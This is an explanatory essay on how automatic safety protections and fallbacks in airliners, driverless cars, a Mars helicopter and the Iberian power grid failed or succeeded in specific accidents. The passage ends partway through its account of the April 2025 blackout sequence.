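On 7 October 2008, the flight computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched the aircraft down without cause. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011), explains the mechanism in detail. It provides much less evidence of how often this happens, because this was the only known case in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340.

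One such event in 28 million flight hours is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere between once in 5 million hours and once in 1.1 billion. The certification guidance allowed a failure of this severity at most once in 10 million hours. The ATSB concluded that the observed rate was acceptable, and it may well have been, but the data do not exclude a true rate twice the limit. Airbus had set itself a stricter target of once in a billion hours. If the aircraft had met that target, the chance of seeing at least one such event in 28 million hours would have been about 3%.

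Two years before the accident, the same data unit on the same aircraft had produced similar false values for 30 minutes, with no reported effect on the flight path. The crew switched it off, and maintenance staff tested it and found nothing wrong. The ATSB thought there had been good reasons not to investigate further, since single faults are common on modern aircraft and rarely matter, although in hindsight the event looks like a missed warning.

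### Spikes 1.2 seconds apart

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. The A330's flight computers therefore monitor this angle, called the angle of attack, using measurements from three data units, and lower the nose if it exceeds a limit. While Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet, one of the units began sending brief false values, or spikes, without marking them as invalid.

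A common defence against one bad unit is to use the median of the three values, and Airbus did so for most measurements. For the angle of attack, however, the computers used the average of units 1 and 2 because of the airflow around the three sensors. If either unit differed too much from the median, the computers ignored both and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they rejected the faulty unit for the rest of the flight. After the 1.2 seconds, they accepted the next pair of values without comparing them with unit 3.

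| False data from unit 1 or 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|
| A jump that persists | the last good value for 1.2 s, then the average of the two other units |
| A steady drift | slightly wrong until the drift reached the threshold, then as for a jump |
| One short spike | the last good value for 1.2 s, then the normal average |
| A second spike that ends within the 1.2 s | no further effect |
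| A second spike still present when the 1.2 s end | an average that includes the spike |

In the case shown in the last row, unit 1 gave an angle of 50.6° and unit 2 gave 2.3°, so the computers used the average, 26°. The median would have been close to 2.3°. The computers normally limit how fast the value can change to protect against sudden errors. They did not apply this limit to the first value after the 1.2 seconds, and once the spike had ended, the limit slowed the return to the correct value.

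Two protective functions responded, one moving the elevators by 4° and the other by 6°. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots could not control the aircraft's pitch with their sidesticks. The aircraft descended 690 feet, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many because they were not wearing seat belts. A larger error would have done less harm, because a spike of 58° would have raised the average above 30°, and the computers would then have switched to a mode without one of the two functions.

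Each flight computer has two channels that check each other's commands. The channels had sampled the spikes at slightly different times, so their commands differed, and a second computer took over the elevators about two seconds after the pitch-down began. But the second computer used the same filter, and less than three minutes later it pitched the aircraft down again. The duplicate hardware could protect against a broken computer, but not against a design error that all the computers shared.

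The error came from an earlier correction. During a test flight of the A340 in December 1991, units 2 and 3 temporarily gave wrong values, and the original filter rejected unit 1, whose values were correct. Airbus then redesigned the filter and introduced the 1.2-second rule. Airbus's safety assessment listed the eventual consequence, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was two units giving false values at once. Engineers had tested the filter against the faults they knew about, but neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen a unit produce repeated spikes.

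The first pitch-down came two minutes after the spikes began, which was enough time to prevent it if someone had known what to look for. After the accident, Airbus gave crews a procedure for this fault. When the fault occurred on another A330 in December 2008, the pilots switched off the faulty unit after 28 seconds and nothing else happened. Airbus also redesigned the filter, and the unit's manufacturer improved its self-tests.

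### Two frozen sensors against a working one

Six years after the Qantas accident, an Airbus pitched down because two of its sensors failed together. Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 passengers, took off from Bilbao in rain. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, one angle-of-attack sensor stuck at 4.2° eight minutes after takeoff, and a second stuck at 4.6° a minute later. The third sensor still worked, but the flight computers used the readings from the two that agreed.

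An angle of attack of about 4° is harmless at low speed. Close to the speed of sound, a wing stalls at a smaller angle, so the computers lower the limit as the aircraft speeds up. Near the top of the climb, the limit fell below the frozen readings and the stall protection lowered the nose. Working sensors would then have measured a smaller angle, and the protection would have stopped. Because the readings were frozen, it stayed active, and any gain in speed lowered the limit further. According to a warning to crews quoted in the pilots' forum thread *OEB Alpha Prot*, in the worst case even pulling the sidestick fully back cannot stop the nose-down command.

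The aircraft lost 4,000 feet, according to the German accident investigators, the BFU (2015). The pilots stopped the descent after about a minute but had to keep pulling the nose up. AeroInside's *Lufthansa A321 near Bilbao on Nov 5th 2014* describes how they and maintenance staff on the ground solved the problem. The pilots first switched off data unit 3, which had the working sensor, but this made no difference. Twelve minutes later, the maintenance staff reported, after reviewing the data, that sensors 1 and 2 seemed to be frozen. The pilots switched off unit 2, the computers changed to a mode without the stall protection, and the aircraft landed safely at Munich.

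According to the ATSB, Airbus had identified this combination of two simultaneous false readings as a danger for the A320 family, which includes the A321, and again for the A330. For the A330, it estimated the probability at below one in a billion per flight hour, based on failure analyses of the data units. Such an estimate depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose each of two sensors fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, the rate is a thousand times higher.

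Freezing water is a cause of this kind. Seven weeks after the Qantas accident, an A320 on a test flight near Perpignan in France also lost two angle-of-attack sensors. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, water had entered them when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier, and it had then frozen. The effect was the opposite of that on the Lufthansa flight. The pilots slowed down to test the stall protection, but the frozen sensors kept showing a low angle, so the protection did not activate. The aircraft stalled and all seven people on board died.

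The Lufthansa captain noticed the first sign of trouble on his display about six minutes after the second sensor froze. A working sensor's reading keeps changing as the aircraft manoeuvres and the air moves, so a check for unchanging values, with some tolerance for smooth cruising flight, might have found the fault in that time. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* lists a design fault by the manufacturer as a contributor. In an emergency directive quoted in the forum post *A330/A340 EAD (AoA PROBES)*, the European regulator EASA told crews to keep one data unit on and switch off the other two if they could not stop a nose-down movement.

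### The 737 MAX and the expected pilot response

MCAS, an automatic function on Boeing's 737 MAX, moved the horizontal tail to lower the nose when the angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with one sensor reading about 21° too high. MCAS repeatedly lowered the nose until the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of sensor failure, killing 157.

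Boeing's engineers had considered a false activation of MCAS, but they expected pilots to counter it. Official guidance let them assume a response within about four seconds. MCAS moved the tail at 0.27° per second, up to 2.5° at a time, so a pilot would have about 1.1° of unwanted movement to correct after four seconds and the full 2.5° after ten. A US congressional investigation found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and judged the result catastrophic.

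MCAS therefore relied on an unchecked sensor and on a plant model with a wrong assumption about pilots. The false reading also triggered a stall warning and made the two pilots' instruments disagree, so they had several problems to sort out at once. If they corrected the tail's position, MCAS could move it again five seconds later.

The Lion Air aircraft had survived the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit suggested switching off the electric motor that moves the tail, and this stopped MCAS. That flight is weak support for Boeing's assumption because the crew relied on an extra pilot's suggestion. The Ethiopian crew switched off the motor too, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not move the tail by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS lowered the nose again.

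Comparing the two angle-of-attack sensors would have revealed the fault before MCAS activated, because MCAS could not activate until the pilots had retracted the flaps. After regulators grounded the fleet, Boeing changed the software to make this comparison. MCAS now stays off if the sensors differ by more than 5.5°, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and never moves the tail further than pilots can counter with the control column. Two sensors cannot show which of them is wrong, but they are enough for MCAS because the aircraft can finish its flight without it.

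### Collision avoidance near the ground

On Qantas 72, Lufthansa 1829 and the two 737 MAX flights, a protection function acted on false data and caused the harm. The regional jet that collided with an army helicopter near Washington on 29 January 2025 had usable data about the helicopter, but its collision avoidance system was designed not to issue a command in that situation. All 64 people on the jet and all three in the helicopter died.

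The system, TCAS (traffic alert and collision avoidance system), sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to determine their distance, direction and altitude. If it predicts a possible collision, it first issues a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" that tells the pilots to look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as a command to climb or descend. If both aircraft have the system, it coordinates their commands. The jet's airline trained its pilots to obey a resolution advisory promptly, even if air traffic control had instructed them otherwise.

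*Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains why TCAS gave no command. The system issues no resolution advisories below 900 feet above the ground during a descent, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The jet's pilots received a traffic advisory some 20 seconds before the impact, but they were trained not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone, and they were busy with a turning approach at night. They saw the helicopter about one second before the collision.

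The 900-foot limit is meant to prevent needless alerts. When engineers chose it, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger commands in aircraft that were landing. Modern transponders transmit whether an aircraft is on the ground, which makes these alerts avoidable, but nobody lowered the limit. The prediction was therefore good enough, but the judgement about when a command does more harm than good was out of date.

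The control tower's collision warning shows why designers worry about needless alerts. In the half hour before the accident, it was audible during 18 of the controller's radio transmissions. The NTSB cites an estimate that 81% to 87% of such warnings are nuisance alerts. The controller responded to the last warning after about six seconds and told the helicopter to pass behind the jet. One of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit button at that moment, which blocked the words "pass behind". The helicopter had no built-in traffic warning system. Its pilots' tablets could have displayed an alert 48 seconds before the collision, but pilots rarely watched them at low altitude and could not hear the alerts through their helmets.

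The NTSB simulated the encounter with ACAS Xa, the successor to TCAS for airplanes. Under the present limits, ACAS Xa would have given the traffic advisory about eight seconds earlier but still would not have issued a command. With commands allowed down to 300 feet, the risk of a near or actual collision fell by more than 90%. This is strong evidence about one encounter, but it does not account for the needless climbs that a lower limit could cause on thousands of other approaches. The NTSB therefore asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to study lower limits before requiring them.

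Records from earlier flights could have revealed the danger years in advance. TCAS had issued about 15 resolution advisories a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport. Radar data from 2018 to early 2025 include 348 occasions when an airplane came within 500 feet of a helicopter on one of two routes. The NTSB's finding of probable cause begins with the helicopter route's position near the runway approach and the FAA's failure to act on such data. The NTSB listed the limitations of the alerting systems only as a contributing factor. In March 2025, the FAA removed the section of the route where the collision happened. The NTSB has recommended that airliners change from TCAS to ACAS X.

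### The JetBlue upset and corrupted data

The nose-down movement of a JetBlue A320 on 30 October 2025 is harder to classify. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigators (BEA), reports that it pitched down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. The movement probably happened during a switch from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, and 18 passengers and four crew had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's preliminary report of January 2026, as summarized in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*.

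Airbus warned in November 2025 that "intense solar radiation" could corrupt data used by the flight controls, as Kammel and Philip reported in *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025). A high-energy particle that strikes a chip can change a stored 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. If the affected bit is part of a control command, a computer that is otherwise working correctly may move the elevators to the wrong position. Airbus traced the weakness to software version L104 running on one type of elevator aileron computer (ELAC), according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*.

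Solar radiation is a doubtful explanation for this flight's sudden descent. Visual Approach's *A320 groundings there was no solar flare* reports that solar radiation was unremarkable on 30 October, and that a strong radiation storm from 11 to 13 November caused no known upsets. *Single event upset*, from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, says a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is a more likely cause. Particles from either source can flip a bit, so the software weakness may be real even if Airbus named the wrong source. AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent* reports that passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer, object that the French notice mentions a switch between computers but not radiation. However, a flipped bit could itself have caused the switch.

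The published findings do not establish whether the first computer issued a bad command before the aircraft switched to the second, or whether the switch itself caused the pitch-down. In the first case, the redundant design worked, but several seconds too late for people not wearing seat belts. In the second, the fallback caused the harm. In either case, the autopilot stayed engaged and limited the loss of height. The NTSB's investigation was still open when Dewi Daniels analysed the incident in an article on safety engineering.

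Standard protections against flipped bits include error-correcting codes and storing three copies of important values. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* guesses that L104 introduced a new function without protecting its data. The guess fits the remedy, which for most aircraft was a return to the previous version, L103+. The particles had presumably been striking the computers all along, and the older software tolerated them. As with the filter on the A330, a revision seems to have removed a protection that nobody had listed as essential.

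Airbus and the regulators acted before they had a full explanation. Their order covered about 6,000 aircraft, some 545 of them in the United States, and within days fewer than 100 still needed the change, according to FLYING.

### Accidents that the same protections prevent

These cases do not show that airliners would be safer without automatic protection, and protection that works leaves little evidence. In July 2012, the speed of an Air France A321 fell unnoticed during its approach to Paris, and the stall protection activated. BEA's *Undetected Decrease in Approach Speed* (2014) records no damage. The pilots might have noticed in time without the protection, but Airbus designed it for this kind of event. On Qantas 72 itself, the filter stopped almost all of the many spikes.

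Airbus told the ATSB that aircraft with complex flight control systems, such as the A320 and A330, have a lower accident rate than earlier generations. This is some evidence that the systems help, but newer aircraft also have better engines, navigation and pilot training. The ATSB knew of no systematic study of how often design errors in flight control software contribute to accidents. Without one, nobody can calculate the systems' net safety benefit, the way they partly can for emergency braking by comparing cars with and without it.

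The corrections also differ in whether they give the protection system more or less authority. After the 737 MAX crashes, Boeing reduced what MCAS could do and made it easier to override. After the Lufthansa incident, crews learned how to switch off the stall protection. The NTSB's simulations of the Washington collision support giving collision avoidance more authority near the ground. Always choosing the less intrusive protection would have avoided some of the false pitch-downs but kept the 900-foot limit on collision avoidance.

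## Accidents with driverless cars and robots

A car, unlike an airliner in flight, can stop when something goes wrong, so designers of driverless cars use stopping, or pulling over and then stopping, as the fallback for almost any problem. The industry calls the resulting state a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the standard behind this term requires only a stable, stopped vehicle and a lower risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk.

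A regulatory filing by the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) describes which of these fallbacks its cars used after a fault. After a moderate fault, a car pulled over. If it lost part of its main driving system, it slowed gradually and avoided dangerous places such as intersections. If it lost the whole system, it stopped quickly in its lane. This scale ranks faults by how well the car can still drive and leaves out what is around or underneath it.

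### The pedestrian under the Cruise robotaxi

Cruise's most serious accident happened in San Francisco on the evening of 2 October 2023. The filing includes an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Koopman combined into one timeline.

A robotaxi with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a green light. On the far side of the intersection, a pedestrian was crossing against her signal. During the 2.6 seconds she took to cross the robotaxi's lane, the robotaxi accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph, because its software predicted she would be out of the way in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path. The robotaxi's predictions for her and the Nissan were now consistent with a collision, but its planning software checked only whether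 either would enter the robotaxi's own path. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph, and its driver later fled.

The impact threw her into the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could just have avoided her if it had braked at that instant, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. But by then the software was tracking her only intermittently. It ordered braking when it detected something unidentified on the road ahead, a quarter of a second before the car hit her at 18.6 mph. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. That may be right, but Koopman notes that the industry commonly bases its safety claims on reacting faster than humans.

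The robotaxi ran over the pedestrian and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The software's choice of fallback depended on three distinctions:

| Distinction | Value in the software | Reality | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large vehicle or possible person | possible person | person | called for a cautious response |
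| Location of the impact | side | front | pull over instead of an emergency stop |
| Already in the outermost lane | no | yes | set off again |
| Person under the car | no category in the published analysis | yes | none |

The software inferred the location of the impact from the positions of objects it had tracked just beforehand. The car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the laser sensors, which detected only a raised leg pointing towards the next lane, so the software registered a side collision. Even so, the car should have stayed where it was because it was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on its map. The software had also failed to identify her as a pedestrian, but this made no difference at this stage because it treated every unidentified object as a possible person.

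Correcting either of the two wrong values would probably have prevented the dragging. It would not have closed the gap in the model. Suppose a car really does hit a cyclist with its side, and the cyclist falls under the rear wheels. All three distinctions could then be correct, and the car would still pull over and drag the cyclist along. The possible impact locations were front, rear, left and right, so the software had no way to represent someone under the car. (Exponent's published analysis is heavily redacted and might omit a relevant check. If there was one, it didn't work.)

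A monitor meant for a different problem ended the dragging. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's motion, so one wheel turned at a different rate from the others. According to Luu's notes on the investigation, the software mistook this for a failed wheel-speed sensor and stopped the car early. The pullover could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Stopping was the right response, but it was slow. The car had been moving for four seconds before the fault registered, and it needed another three to stop. Exponent describes this as an immediate stop, but Koopman points out that the car's fault level called for gradual slowing. Moderately hard braking (5 m/s²) would have stopped it from 7.7 mph in about 0.7 seconds.

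The car had enough information to do better. It had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras showed her legs throughout the dragging. Koopman says the car behaved as if it had forgotten her. A person who disappears from tracking just after a collision a few feet away is still nearby, and he argues that the car should not have moved again without a remote operator's permission. The remote assistance centre connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. Waiting those few seconds would have done almost no harm. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the lane quickly because robotaxis had been criticised for blocking streets.

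### The Uber test car in Tempe

The Cruise car should have stayed still, whereas an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, should have braked sooner. On the night of 18 March 2018, it killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its sensors first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB's report lists how the software classified her from then on:

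| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | unknown object | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and unknown object | alternating between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | stationary, partly in the car's way |
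| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. It therefore could not detect that the woman was moving steadily sideways, and predicted that she would either stay where she was or follow the lane like ordinary traffic. The software could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it kept classifying her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

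The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact, and it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this delay because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay, the software was supposed to verify the hazard and look for another path, or the operator in the driver's seat could take over, but the operator received no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software could brake hard only if this would still prevent the collision, not merely to make it less severe, so the car slowed gently, sounded an alert and hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

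The lost position history probably mattered more than the delay. When the delay began, the car was a little over 20 m from the point of impact. Braking immediately at 7 m/s², the most Uber's software allowed, would have cut the impact speed to roughly 20 mph. But the software also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at more than 30 mph. If the software had recognised her path 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car could have stopped several metres short of her within both limits.

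The car, a Volvo, had factory-fitted systems for avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but they were inactive whenever Uber's software was in control. The human operator was supposed to handle emergencies, but she was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. Uber had previously removed a second operator from its test cars. Uber's design, like Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS, relied on a person responding promptly to a rare event.

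### Waymo cars at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco. Videos showed driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The model did include dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat an intersection with dark signals as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests for confirmation came in faster than usual and a backlog built up. Some cars waited so long that they added to the congestion.

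A queue like this can grow quickly. Suppose five operators each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer ten a minute. If a power cut raises the number of requests to 15 a minute, 100 cars are waiting after 20 minutes, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. The fallback works for a single car, but not when many need it at once. It is wrong to assume that cars need help independently of each other, and the same false assumption of independence made the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa flight look less likely than they were.

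Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis, according to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Operators may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings shows that most of its cars could handle a dark traffic signal at least some of the time. The company did not say how many cars got stuck or for how long, so the figure can't be used as a success rate. If 1% of the crossings had involved a long wait, Waymo cars would have blocked intersections 70 times that day.

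### The last flight of Ingenuity

A helicopter's nearest equivalent to stopping is landing. NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity navigated by tracking features of the ground, such as pebbles, from one camera image to the next. On 18 January 2024, it took off on its 72nd flight, a short vertical hop, above sand ripples with little texture. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the company AeroVironment investigated the accident and found that the navigation software ran out of features to track about 20 seconds after takeoff.

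The investigators think Ingenuity most likely miscalculated its horizontal speed and was moving sideways when it touched down on a slope. The impact tilted the helicopter sharply, and the sudden load broke its rotor blades. The investigators had limited data and some photographs, so they could not be certain of the sequence. Ingenuity had already flown far more than its planned five flights, and its designers had intended the navigation system for flat, textured ground.

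A check for unfamiliar input might have flagged the bare sand, but the helicopter would still have had to land, and it had lost the accurate estimate of sideways speed that a safe landing required. A car with a similar fault could simply brake, because its wheels keep it from drifting sideways.

### Two Teslas stationary on freeways

Stopping can also be dangerous for a car if the traffic behind it is fast. In October 2025, two Tesla drivers died when other vehicles ran into their stationary cars on American freeways. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* describes the first crash, in Florida, where a truck hit a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane. *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on* (Lambert, 2026) reports the other, in Mesa, Arizona.

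Electrek matched both crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the US road safety regulator. These list the driver assistance system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as zero. Tesla redacted the description of each crash and the software version (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Electrek considers it an obvious possibility that the system braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, but acknowledges that the Florida driver could also have fallen ill while the system held the car in place. The public record does not show whether either stop was a mistake, a deliberate fallback or the driver's own doing, so neither crash can count as evidence that an automatic fallback failed.

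The danger to a stationary car does not depend on why it stopped. If a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², stopping from 65 mph takes about 128 m. A driver at that speed who recognises the stationary car only when it is 100 m ahead will hit it at about 37 mph. On a 25 mph street, the same driver needs only 29 m to stop.

### Stopping as the default

Despite these cases, there is a good argument for stopping by default. A stationary car cannot run anyone over, and it gives people time to find out what is wrong. Stopping also requires less of the machine than any other response. A car that pulls over has to steer, locate the edge of the road and predict what other road users will do, and any of these abilities may be what has just failed. Cruise's scale of faults reflects this, because a stop in the lane was the only option left after the most serious failures. Automatic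 emergency braking roughly halves crashes into the vehicle ahead, which is further evidence that slowing down is usually the right response to a predicted collision.

The two cases with the best technical records support the rule. In San Francisco, the Cruise robotaxi injured the pedestrian further because it moved again after stopping, so the accident is evidence in favor of stopping. Even after it stopped for good, with a wheel on her leg, emergency workers asked the remote operators to keep it still while they freed her. In Tempe, earlier braking would have prevented the collision.

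Critics of the rule can reply that its safety depends on facts outside the car. A stop is much more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street, and a car that stops in front of a fire station may delay an ambulance or fire engine. In the Waymo case, safety also depended on how many other cars stopped at the same time. Designers can include some of these facts in the model, such as the speed limit and the location of fire stations. The number of stopped cars is harder to include because no single car can measure it, so the company would have to monitor its whole fleet.

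Pulling over after a collision is meant to avoid blocking traffic, but it moves the car again when its model may be least reliable. Koopman would therefore allow no movement after a collision until the positions of all pedestrians and cyclists are known, including anyone who might be under the car. He accepts that the car may block the road for a short time while it waits for remote assistance. This is a minor drawback on a city street. The choice is harder on a freeway, because each second in a live lane puts the people in the car at risk, while moving could injure someone trapped beneath it. A fixed rule to stay or to move will sometimes be wrong there.

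Remote confirmation was also the bottleneck during the San Francisco power cut, but Koopman's remedy would not necessarily make such jams worse. Collisions are rare and mostly happen one at a time, so an operator will usually be free, whereas a power cut can darken hundreds of traffic signals at once. A company could therefore require confirmation after every collision but let its cars cross dark intersections without it. An earthquake would strain this arrangement because it could cause collisions and a power cut together.

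### The changes since

After the Tempe crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's position history when its classification changed, and to allow hard braking to make an unavoidable collision less severe. The company also put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the monitoring began to address the lack of supervision. The position-history change is the most general repair because it helps with any object that is hard to classify, not only a person pushing a bicycle.

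Cruise updated its software and, in November 2023, issued a recall covering 950 vehicles. The company said the update addressed the underlying issues, but did not explain in its public summary whether the new software could represent a person under the car. General Motors, which owned most of Cruise, stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, so the revised fallback never built up a long record in driverless service.

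Waymo moved in the other direction and set out to make its cars wait less. It announced that it would give them information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It is also revising the cars' requests for confirmation from human operators, which it designed when it had fewer cars on the road. If the cars handle dark signals as well as Waymo believes, these changes should prevent most of the queue. But they also remove a human check at intersections where other drivers may behave unpredictably without working lights. Outsiders cannot judge the trade-off without knowing how often operators refused permission to proceed, and Waymo's account does not include that number.

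During the power cut, the company eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Sending these instructions required a working connection to the cars. If a power cut also disabled the mobile network, a car waiting for confirmation might have to stay in the intersection until someone reached it in person.

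## The Iberian blackout of April 2025

In an emergency, a power grid's main automatic fallback is to disconnect some customers, since it cannot stop safely the way a car can by pulling over. On 28 April 2025 this fallback operated as designed in Spain and Portugal, but more than 50 million people still lost power. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators to find out why. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a presentation of the panel's final report, describes the event as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years and the first due to overvoltage.

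### Frequency, voltage and reactive power

A grid's frequency depends on the balance between generation and demand, and is almost the same everywhere in a connected grid. Voltage differs from place to place and depends mostly on reactive power, which flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing any work. Capacitors supply reactive power and raise the voltage nearby. Inductors, including most motors, absorb it and lower the voltage. Bialek explains in *Iberian blackout* that a transmission line both supplies and absorbs reactive power. The amount it supplies hardly changes, but the amount it absorbs rises with the square of the current. Suppose a line supplies 60 MVAr (the unit of reactive power) and absorbs 80 MVAr at full current, so it absorbs a net 20 MVAr. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 20 MVAr and supplies a net 40 MVAr. Lightly loaded lines therefore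 raise the voltage.

### What load shedding assumes

In under-frequency load shedding, relays at substations disconnect different groups of customers at different frequencies, so that only as many lose power as necessary. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) simulates an Iberian-style collapse with six stages of shedding between 49 and 48 Hz, each disconnecting 7.5% of demand. If a grid with these stages loses 12% of its generation, the first stage slows the fall in frequency and the second reverses it.

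The relay measures only frequency and has only one possible response. A falling frequency does mean that demand exceeds generation, but it does not show why generation is missing or whether more is about to disconnect. If plants are disconnecting because the voltage is too high, the shortage is a symptom of the high voltage.

ENTSO-E's draft *System Defence Plan* (2022) checks Europe's defence plan on a model with the same limitation. This single-busbar model treats the grid as if every generator and customer were connected at one point. That is a sensible simplification for studying frequency, and the model includes generators that disconnect when they shouldn't. But a single point has no transmission lines, so the model cannot represent a voltage rise that spreads from one region to another.

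Load shedding can also fail when its model includes the problem. In July 2025, part of the Czech grid became isolated with far too little generation for its demand. ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026) reports that load shedding could not stop the frequency from falling and the area collapsed immediately. The shortage was too large for the scheme to correct. In Iberia, load shedding had worked during the July 2021 separation, but in the April 2025 blackout the main danger was in a variable that the relays did not measure.

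### From oscillations to collapse

The trouble began half an hour earlier with two episodes in which power, voltage and grid frequency oscillated. The first began at 12:03, had a frequency of 0.63 Hz and came from power electronics in southern Spain. The second began at 12:19 and was a slower oscillation of the Iberian grid against that of eastern Europe. Operators damped both by reducing exports to France and reconnecting transmission lines.

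The same measures raised the voltage. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) reports that reconnecting 11 lines improved the damping but made the overvoltage worse. With less power spread over more lines, each line carried less current. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large inductors that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was low during the oscillations. At 12:32 the voltage on the 400 kV network was still below 420 kV, within the normal range.

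Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the panel's final report:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW. Smaller wind and solar units lose 208 MW, and net demand on local networks rises by about 317 MW. |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnect near Badajoz. |
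| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnect in several regions. |
| 12:33:19 | Iberia starts to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. The frequency falls and load shedding begins. |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open. |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, disconnects. |

Most Spanish wind and solar plants operated at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Albustami and Taha calculate that the 500 MW cut removed about 100 MVAr of absorption, assuming a power factor of 0.98. The Granada trip removed another 165 MVAr. Each loss raised the voltage at other plants and brought them closer to disconnecting.

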